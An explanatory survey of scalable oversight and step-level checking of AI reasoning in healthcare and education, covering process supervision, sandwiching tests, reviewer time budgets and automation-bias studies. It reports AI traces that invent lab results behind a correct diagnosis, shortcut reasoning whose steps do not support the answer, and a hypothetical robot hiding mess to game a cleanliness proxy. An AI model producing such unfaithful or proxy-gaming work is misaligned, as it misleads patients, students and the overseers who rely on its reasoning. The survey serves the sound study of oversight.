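# Scalable oversight for step-level verification of AI reasoning in education and healthcare

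## Reasoning steps, and why a right answer is not enough

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise AI work that is too long, too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. One way is step-level verification, in which a person or a program checks the individual steps that led to an answer as well as the answer itself. Such oversight matters in medicine and teaching, where large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) work through patient cases and school problems in long written chains of steps. A wrong step can harm a patient or mislead a student even when the final answer is right.

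### Traces, steps and trajectories

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work on a problem into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query is the question and any documents the model receives with it. The reasoning trace is what the model writes as it works toward its answer. A step is a unit of the trace that a checker can judge separately.

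Step boundaries are a matter of convention. Simple programs split the trace at every sentence or blank line, but models format their writing differently, so the same argument might be split into four steps or fourteen. Some researchers use another model to split the trace. A report of "one wrong step" therefore means little unless the reader knows how big a step is.

Many systems also act as agents, which can order a test or search a database and then use the result in later steps. The full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and their results is called a trajectory. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) includes one from a diagnostic agent working on the case of a young man with a firm nodule in one testicle. At step 18, the agent writes that a seminoma or a related tumour is less likely, partly because the patient has a normal level of alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a blood protein that some of these tumours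 release. It then requests a pathologist's reading of the tissue images. The request is sensible, but the inference is weaker than it looks because pure seminomas do not produce AFP, so a normal value hardly counts against one. A checker that gave step 18 a single mark could not assess the request and the inference separately.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. A ten-step trace therefore gets one mark under outcome supervision and ten under process supervision. Outcome supervision takes much less work, since an answer key is enough and nobody has to read the trace, and Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers often measure reasoning by the final answer alone. But a sound derivation gets the same mark as one that reaches the right answer by luck, and developers who train a model on those marks reinforce both.

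Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning are not rare on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 test of mathematical reasoning, where the rate of faulty traces with correct answers reached 51.8 percent on olympiad-level questions. Newer models may well do better. Lee and Hockenmaier mention shortcut reasoning as one cause, in which a model guesses the answer directly from the query and writes steps that do not support it.

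### Two right answers that rest on wrong steps

A student simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers. Her answer is correct, but her method is unjustified because the sixes are digits, not factors. The number 16 means 10 + 6, and 64 means 60 + 4. The proper method is to divide both numbers by 16.

The student was lucky that crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gave the right answer. If the digits are a, b and c, the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and crossing out b leaves a/c. The two are equal only when c(9a + b) = 10ab, as in 16/64, where both sides are 60. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists every proper fraction with two-digit numbers for which the method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 proper fractions of this form without a zero, so the method works for about one in ninety. A teacher who marks only the answer to 16/64 tells the student that her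 method works, even though it turns 12/24 into 1/4, half the true value.

Even people who see the invalid step may not object to it. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who performed this cancellation in front of an engineering class. No student commented for more than a minute and a half. This is a single anecdote, but teachers will probably find it believable.

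*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a better-documented classroom case. Benny, who was twelve, worked through a self-study programme in which an aide checked pupils' answers against a key, and pupils needed 80 percent to move on. He progressed faster than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. When Erlwanger interviewed him, he converted 2/10 to 1.2 by adding the top and bottom numbers and then placing a decimal point. For .7 × .5, he correctly counted decimal places to position the point and got .35, but he used the same rule for addition and got .07 for .3 + .4.

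Benny's correct answers could also be marked wrong, because the key listed only one form of each. If the key had 1/2, an aide would mark 2/4 wrong. Benny concluded that answers that looked different were really the same "no matter what the key says". When he scored below 80 percent, he studied the pattern of correct answers and changed his own to fit. This is a single, old case, but it shows what a pupil can learn from a system that checks only answers.

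The medical example comes from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of clinical reasoning traces with deliberately planted errors. In one trace, step 5 includes an alpha-fetoprotein (AFP) result that is not in the case, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it. The trace still ends with the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma, which is a germ cell tumour.

Doctors use AFP to help identify the tumour and, after surgery, to check whether treatment has worked and whether the tumour has come back. According to *Ovarian teratoma in children*, the level is rarely high in ovarian teratomas, whereas a raised level is characteristic of yolk sac tumour, a malignant relative. In *Ultrasonographic and clinicopathological features of pelvic yolk sac tumors in women*, all 16 patients had raised AFP. If the next patient has a similar mass and nobody has measured her AFP, a model that habitually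 fills in a normal value would hide the absence of the blood result most likely to point to a yolk sac tumour. The invented figure could also harm the first patient, even though her diagnosis was correct, because it would give her doctors a false baseline for follow-up.

Zheng and colleagues describe other errors of the same kind. In one, a case contains no result for creatinine (a measure of kidney function), yet the reasoning includes the claims that creatinine is normal and contrast dye is safe. This error does no harm if the patient's kidneys are healthy, but the dye could seriously harm a patient whose kidneys are failing. In another, a woman with chronic jaw pain has already had all her right back teeth extracted without relief. The reasoning reaches the correct diagnosis, but it first cites an X-ray finding of a leftover root fragment, which is not in the case and could lead a dentist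 who believed it to operate again.

The builders planted these errors, so the examples show only that a fluent trace can combine an invented fact with a correct diagnosis, not how often models write such traces on their own.

The two errors also need different kinds of checking. Anyone who knows fractions can catch the cancelled sixes from the page alone. The AFP value looks ordinary, so a reader can catch it only by checking the patient's record and finding that the value isn't there.

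### What makes a step good

Researchers use a confusing number of terms for the quality of a step. Lee and Hockenmaier sort them into four criteria:

- **Groundedness**: the step agrees with the facts in the query.
- **Validity**: the step contains no error of logic or calculation. On a common definition, it follows from the earlier steps or at least does not contradict them.
- **Coherence**: the earlier steps have already supplied what this step needs.
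- **Utility**: the step helps to reach the correct answer.

A step can fail one of these criteria and pass the rest. The false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76. Coherence is a looser notion. A trace that suddenly adds 42 to 16 without explaining where the 42 came from is incoherent, although the addition may be valid if a reader can work out the source of the number. Lee and Hockenmaier concede that judging coherence is subjective, and that annotators have disagreed over whether a trivial step is necessary.

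Cancelling the sixes fails on validity, although it is grounded, since both numbers appear in the problem, and it leads to the correct answer. The invented AFP result fails on groundedness, although what steps 8 and 9 conclude from it could be good medicine if the result were real. Neither error necessarily lowers the utility score. This is a problem because utility is the easiest criterion to score by machine. A program can estimate how often a model reaches the correct answer from a given step using only an answer key, with no human annotator. Such a score looks like process supervision but can still pass the same lucky errors that outcome supervision passes.

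Coherence is often a matter of style in a mathematics solution, but in medicine a lapse in coherence, such as a missing precondition, can be the most dangerous fault in the trace. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a recommendation for a contrast scan that never mentions the need to check kidney function, an omission that could occur even if every sentence in the trace were true.

All four criteria apply to the text as written. Whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer is a separate property, faithfulness.

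Good steps also serve different purposes in education and healthcare. Suppose the student with 16/64 asks an AI tutor whether 1/4 is correct. A good reply might ask her to try the same trick on 12/24 and compare the result with what she already knows about halves. This is better teaching because it withholds both the verdict and the method. But a clinical assistant that noticed a dangerous potassium level would fail the doctor and the patient if it responded with a leading question. A checker that measures progress towards the answer will therefore tend to mark down a tutor's best steps. The tutor's success depends on what the student can do unaided next week, which the trace cannot show.

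*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that a tutoring system may seem helpful while it weakens long-term learning, and that a medical answer may seem plausible to a non-expert while being dangerously wrong. Even with better oversight methods, people still have to decide what a good result would be.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching test

Judging steps by these criteria takes someone who knows the subject and has the time, and such people are in short supply. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for getting safe behaviour when the designers know what they want, or can find out in a given case, but cannot check often. Their example is an office cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but set aside a stray cellphone. The robot could ask people whether they have lost anything,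 but it can't ask about every object.

Amodei and colleagues suggested, as part of their answer, that the system learn substitutes that are easier to measure than a full evaluation, along with the conditions under which each substitute holds. The robot could use visible dirt in place of a detailed human inspection. It might then sweep the mess under the rug, but they argued that occasional reliable inspections would discourage this. In the AFP example, the matching diagnosis corresponds to the visibly clean floor, and a specialist's reading of the whole trace corresponds to the inspection.

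*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes IBM Watson's oncology tool, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it based its recommendations on guidelines and journal articles instead. These recommendations were often too general to help in practice, and the system could not adapt to new clinical situations.

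By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the cost of supervision towards its difficulty. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate. More time solves only the first problem, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with full information and no hurry, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. A cancer specialist who reviews an AI's treatment plan is mostly short of time, whereas a family doctor reviewing the same plan may also lack the knowledge to judge it.

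Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, to test oversight methods meant for supervisors who know less than the system. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts judge how well it went only at the end. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice.

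Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Two groups of five people each worked on 100 questions. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers excluded one participant from each group's results because those two did so well unaided that they hardly counted as non-experts. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84 percent unaided, compared with 57 percent for the others.

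The result is encouraging but small, and the model is now several generations old. A more specific weakness here is that the experiment used answer keys in place of experts, so it measured final answers, which is outcome supervision. A participant who reached the correct option by relying on a false claim from the model scored the same as one who caught the claim. A sandwiching study of clinical or classroom reasoning would need experts who mark the steps and who are still better than the model at the task. The second requirement gets harder to meet as models improve.

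In everyday use, no expert checks the final answer, and usually no person checks most of the steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that human oversight of very powerful models will cost too much to cover every action, even where people have a method that works. It describes a quickly spreading solution in which cheaper AI judges do most of the checking. These judges are less accurate than the oversight they replace, and typically weaker than the systems they check.

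## What checking every step would cost in time and expertise

Developers turn to AI judges because checking every step would take people too much time and expertise. Two short calculations estimate how often a long trace contains an error and how long a person would need to look for it.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a trace of n steps contains no error is then 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.99ⁿ. That is 82 percent for 20 steps and 37 percent for 100. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over long traces:

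| Accuracy per step | 20 steps wholly right | 100 steps wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

For 95 percent of its 100-step traces to be wholly right, a model could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

The figures hold as long as each step has a 99 percent chance of being right when all the earlier steps were right, even if the steps are not fully independent. Steps after the first mistake do not affect the figures, because an invented blood result makes the trace wrong whether the model relies on it in four later steps or in none.

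The figures change if 99 percent is an average over all steps and the wrong steps cluster. If errors always come in blocks of five, a 100-step trace has 20 blocks, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and 82 percent of traces are clean instead of 37 percent. Traces still average one wrong step each, but the wrong steps are concentrated in fewer traces. Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. If half of a clinic's cases are easy (99.9 percent of steps right) and half are hard (98.1 percent), the average is still 99 percent, but 90 percent of the easy traces are clean and only 15 percent of the hard ones are.

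Models also correct themselves. If a model corrects half of its errors before the end of the trace, 61 percent of 100-step traces finish with no uncorrected errors. Self-correction saves the reviewer little reading, because she has to read both the error and the correction to know that it worked. It also comes too late for some actions. If an agent has already messaged a patient the wrong dose, fixing its reasoning ten steps later doesn't recall the message.

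### Why the best models still need checking

The 1 percent error rate is an assumption, but a recent test suggests that it isn't too high even for the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. The researchers used these tries to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent on the stricter measure.

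The results also give some evidence on whether errors are independent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have got 16 tries in a row right about 70 percent of the time, but it did so 92.4 percent of the time. Most of the difference arose because a model that fails a question tends to fail it on every try. Failures across the four variants were much closer to independent. The 12 best models scored only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than they would have if failures on different variants were independent. The steps of a trace are more like variants than repeated tries, because each poses a new question, so the simple formula may not be far off. But these were single questions, and a chain in which each step builds on the last could behave differently.

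These scores don't measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had got wrong. However, most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers did not choose the questions to be hard for those models.

People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. A doctor or teacher who skips the steps that look easy may therefore skip the ones most likely to be wrong, such as a number the model read from a scanned laboratory report. A second model is not a safe substitute for a human reviewer, since in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

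Kelly and colleagues also found that in 42 of 132 failures at simple text procedures, the working contained the correct result but the final answer was different. Most of the 132 failures came from the smallest models. A reviewer has to check both the steps and whether the final answer follows from them.

### Fifty minutes a case

If each step takes 30 seconds to check, a person needs 50 minutes to check a 100-step trace. Twenty such traces take 16 hours and 40 minutes, or about two working days.

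A reviewer could save time by stopping at the first error and sending the trace back. If each step independently had a 1 percent chance of containing an error, she would read an average of 63 steps instead of 100, which would take about 32 minutes. This estimate excludes the time to review the new attempt and assumes that she notices every error, although professionals miss some.

The figure of 30 seconds per step is a guess, and it depends on where the step boundaries fall. Splitting a trace into fewer, longer steps doesn't reduce the amount of text to check. Some measurements suggest the guess is low. People took a median of one minute to answer the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which the researchers chose for their simplicity. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, a teacher took 41.5 seconds for each judgement of her students' writing, including a spoken comment. That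 figure comes from one teacher in a vendor's own example, and she was giving an overall verdict rather than checking each claim.

Thirty seconds may be plenty to check the cancelled sixes in 16/64, but it is probably too little to check the invented AFP result, because a reviewer has to look everywhere the value might be to show that it is missing.

Whatever the exact figure, checking every step would take far more time than clinicians now have. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes and 22 seconds per visit reviewing the patient's record before they had AI help. Fifty minutes is about 15 times as long. If those clinicians spent all of that time on a 100-step trace, they would have about two seconds per step.

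### The review budget for each action

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that this shortage of time is the central problem. When an AI takes many actions, people might eventually understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it. They can't spend that long on all of them, so they have to limit the time they spend on each, and that limit determines how subtle a problem they can detect. A good oversight method lets people check more effectively in the same amount of time. Shlegeris accepts that scalable oversight also includes supervising a very powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties no human could understand, which is how people often describe it, but he thinks the shortage of time is more important.

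He concedes that the distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions. If checking one action would use up a project's entire budget, it hardly matters whether people could understand it in principle. But he expects much of the danger to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. Reviewers would probably catch a harmful action by such a model if they spent the project's whole budget on checking it, but they could easily miss it in the review it would actually get.

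Bowman and colleagues adopt the rival view in their definition, that the main obstacle is the reviewer's ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models oversight mathematically as a game between unequal players with ratings like those used in chess. In this model, the chance of success depends on the capabilities of both the overseer and the system it oversees.

For the errors described so far, Shlegeris seems to me right in the main, so far as doctors and teachers are concerned.

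Anyone with access to the patient's record could have found that the AFP result was missing. His account fits less well when extra time wouldn't help, for instance if an AI recommended a treatment based on a pattern in the data that no clinician recognised.

In the comments on Shlegeris's post, a reader asked what it would mean to understand a single action, since a maze-solving AI's left turn makes sense only as part of its plan for the whole maze. The reply gave the example of an AI that submits a change to a program. To judge the change, a reviewer has to understand some of the surrounding code and what the change was for, and can read the AI's full trajectory if necessary. A later reply clarified that the reviewer needs to know only how good the proposed solution is, not what the best solution would be.

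Another comment suggested that in the maze it is probably fine to judge only where the AI ends up and how long it took, because nobody cares about the individual turns. In medicine and teaching, the individual steps do matter. A needless biopsy, for example, harms the patient even if it leads to the right diagnosis.

Shlegeris also suggests that larger models may learn more from each piece of feedback. If so, developers might do better to buy a few expensive reviews than many cheap ones, and a specialist could reasonably spend 50 minutes on one trace. This argument applies to training but not to clinical use, where a careful review of one patient's case does not check the next patient's.

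He distinguishes low throughput, where reviewers can't get through enough work, from high latency, where their verdicts arrive too late. A teacher can wait until the evening for a review of next week's lesson plan, but an emergency doctor can't wait 50 minutes for a review of a treatment decision.

### What clinicians' reviews take in practice

Much of the evidence on review time in medicine comes from patient portals, the websites where patients write to their doctors. An AI model drafts a reply, and a clinician edits it before sending. This is similar to checking a reasoning trace, because the clinician has to read the text, compare it with what she knows about the patient and fix what is wrong.

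According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a time saving of about 7 percent. Only the NYU researchers measured time, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

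*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Dartmouth announcement, estimates how much editing a draft needs from the text alone. The researchers collected about 146,000 conversations, trained models on 144,000 of them and drew much smaller test sets from the rest. For each test message, a judge model compared an AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. It counted the content that matched (M) and the content the clinician would have to add (A) or delete (D). The score is 2M/(2M + A + D), which the researchers treat as the share of editing work that the draft saves.

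The best models saved 25 to 26 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, a clinician would have to delete about 80 percent of the draft and still write 57 percent of her own reply. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, said in the Dartmouth announcement that editing 75 percent of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch. He guessed that drafts would help substantially only once physicians were editing less than 30 percent. The team left timing actual edits to future work.

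The score probably exaggerates how much clinicians would edit. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it saved only 24 percent, slightly less than the best models did. But few doctors would rewrite most of a colleague's sound reply. A clinician given a draft may accept wording, or even advice, that she would not have chosen herself.

The NYU team followed more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Clinicians started from the AI draft in 19.4 percent of the cases where they saw one. Their median response time was 331 seconds with the draft and 355 seconds without it. They presumably chose the better drafts, so they might have saved less time if they had used every draft.

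Unused drafts also take time to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135 percent to the time needed to read the patient's message. If the medians are treated as averages, saving 24 seconds on a fifth of messages averages less than five seconds per message overall. That saving disappears if clinicians spend more than about six seconds on each draft they reject.

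Other studies of portal messages have also found that AI drafts save little or no time. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, reading time rose, reply time did not change and replies became longer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another study in which the time spent on messages stayed the same but clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion fell, so drafts may still make the work feel easier.

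The results are better for clinical notes. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combines 17 studies that counted the time for review and editing, and finds that AI tools significantly reduced documentation time. The results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies with unfavourable results were missing. Still, the difference is plausible, because a doctor who has just seen the patient can check a note against her memory of the visit, whereas she may have to go back to the record to check a reply to a portal message.

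### What teachers' reviews take

The closest comparison from teaching is a randomised trial of FeedbackWriter, a tool that suggests feedback on essays for teaching assistants to adopt, edit or discard. The trial took place in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 assistants (University of Michigan Engineering, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, 2026). According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), grading took about as long with the tool as without it, and the assistants spent much of that time checking the suggestions one by one. The feedback they wrote with the tool was more comprehensive and of higher quality.

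In another study of teaching assistants, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), the assistants used AI drafts in 54 percent of the feedback they gave. The drafts led them to give more feedback, but reviewing and verifying the drafts added work.

Developers sometimes assume larger savings. *Edhivo* (2026), which presents a grading platform for universities, estimates a saving of more than eight hours for a 200-student assessment. It assumes that grading open-ended answers by hand takes five minutes per student and estimates that auditing the AI's grades takes two and a half. The FeedbackWriter result suggests that halving the time is optimistic, at least where the reviewer checks every suggestion.

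### When no single reviewer knows enough

All these calculations assume that one person can judge every step, which is often untrue in medicine. In the case of the young man with the testicular nodule, a cancer specialist could judge what a normal AFP level implies, but a pathologist would have to judge the reading of the tissue images. If the patient also had kidney disease, a third doctor might need to approve the contrast dye.

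Even a single specialty can be too broad for one reviewer. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tested GPT-4 on common patient questions in ophthalmology, with about 20 questions for each of nine subspecialties. The researchers recruited 25 subspecialists to write the questions, and 22 of them also graded the answers. Those answers were short, and checking a long reasoning trace about one complicated patient could easily require more kinds of expertise.

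Dividing the review among specialists either takes more of their time or leaves gaps in the checking. If three specialists each read an entire 100-step trace at 30 seconds a step, they spend two and a half hours in total, compared with 50 minutes for one reviewer. If each reads only the steps in her own field, the total stays at 50 minutes, but nobody checks whether the steps are consistent across fields. The cancer specialist may approve a scan on the assumption that the kidneys are healthy, while the kidney specialist never learns that anyone has proposed a scan. The case also has to wait for whichever specialist is free last.

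Some researchers try to combine judgements from people who each know only part of the subject, which would at least avoid the need for one reviewer who knows it all. School subjects are easier to check, since a mathematics teacher can usually judge every step of a fractions exercise. She may still need help with an AI-written lesson that uses medical statistics to teach percentages, because the arithmetic could be correct and the claim about the disease wrong.

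## How often professionals miss errors in AI output

Even a reviewer with enough time and the right specialty can read a wrong step and fail to catch it. AHRQ, the US agency for research into healthcare quality, notes that human review of AI output depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Researchers test this by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the professionals correct. Many of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

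Experimenters have mostly planted errors in short messages, diagnoses and grades, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a doctor or teacher would check a hundred-step reasoning trace.

### Physicians who edited a message and left the error in

Biro and colleagues reported a simulation of message review in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

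Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to correct each of the four errors, and only one corrected all four, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports an average miss rate of 66.6 percent, so the physicians' error recall (the share of errors a checker flags) was about one third.

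A reviewer who did equally badly on reasoning traces would help only modestly. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, her corrections would raise the share of error-free 100-step traces from 37 to 51 percent.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 left each error in place, so at least four must have edited each draft and still missed the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful checking would count those four as careful reviewers.

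The study was small and had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without the AI. Clinicians in practice, such as those in the NYU study, also ignore most drafts, and they may ignore the bad ones more often. But errors were unusually common in the simulation, appearing in four of the 18 drafts. The researchers suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If they are right, a more accurate model would make fewer errors, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. In the survey afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

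### Radiologists and pathologists

Accuracy dropped much more in a radiology experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

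| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggested rating was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that could send a healthy woman for a needless biopsy.

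These figures probably exaggerate the problem in real screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, although that seems unlikely to explain a fall of nearly 60 points.

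In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The experts performed better overall with the AI. But they also replaced correct initial answers with wrong ones after seeing wrong AI advice, at a rate of about 7 percent. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

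The 7 percent figure is much lower than the one from mammography, partly because Rosbach and colleagues counted only the errors that the AI introduced. They did not count cases where an expert was wrong on her own and stayed wrong with the AI, even though she also failed to correct its error.

The experts made half of their estimates under a time limit. The limit did not make them abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their new estimate was further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI when they were rushed, which is worrying given how little time clinicians have for review. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

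### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

A physician who asks a chatbot about a patient gets a fluent written argument, unlike a radiologist rating an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025, tested whether training protects physicians from such advice when it is wrong. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

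Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they chose. Half received unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians graded the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9 percent and the group with errors averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. If the scores average all six cases and the whole loss came from the three altered ones, participants lost about 28 points on each altered case.

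The physicians still missed errors in AI output after taking the course. It may have helped, but we cannot tell from the trial because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection, that the result may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician may also reason badly after a colleague suggests the wrong diagnosis, and that would not be automation bias. All the suggestions in the trial came from ChatGPT, so the results fit either explanation.

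A control group that received the same wrong suggestions under a colleague's name would separate automation bias from the effect of wrong information. If physicians did worse under ChatGPT's name, the difference would be automation bias in the strict sense, but if they did equally badly under both names, wrong information would be enough to explain the result.

The trial had no unaided group, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point difference came from wrong advice and how much from having less good advice. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, while the other group had it on only three. Even a physician who ignored every wrong suggestion might therefore have scored lower because she had less help.

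In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Some of the advice was inaccurate, and physicians often failed to dismiss it under either label. Those with less expertise in the task were especially inclined to agree with it. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the experiment predates ChatGPT and physicians may regard AI differently now.

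A wrong diagnosis does the same harm whether it came from an AI or a person, but the choice of remedy depends on why physicians accept it. If they trusted AI more than other sources, a warning about AI might be enough. If they have trouble setting aside any suggestion once they have read it, they may do better to form their own view first.

### Failing to notice an error and deferring to it

A physician who reads the advice about stomach viruses may never think of ketoacidosis, or she may think of it but defer, assuming that the AI must have had a reason to rule it out. In the first case she needs something to direct her attention to the child's symptoms, and in the second she needs grounds for overruling the AI. Most experiments record only the final answer, so researchers can't tell whether a physician missed the error or noticed it and deferred.

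The best evidence that professionals fail to notice AI errors comes from an eye-tracking study of breast screening. Sánchez describes ten readers from Britain's National Health Service who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts marking suspicious areas. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Many hardly looked at these cancers, so they probably failed to notice them rather than overruling their own suspicions. The study was small, and its researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

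The best evidence of deference comes from teaching. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers the 5 was too harsh, because the exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and for others it was too lenient, because the exercise had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI had, then asked each teacher what grade the work deserved.

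When the grade of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the teachers' distance from the fair grade by 22 percent. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

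Under either label, the teachers left much of the error uncorrected. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points off. On average, the teachers removed about half of that error when the grade was too harsh and little more than a third when it was too lenient. The label accounted for a small part of the error that remained.

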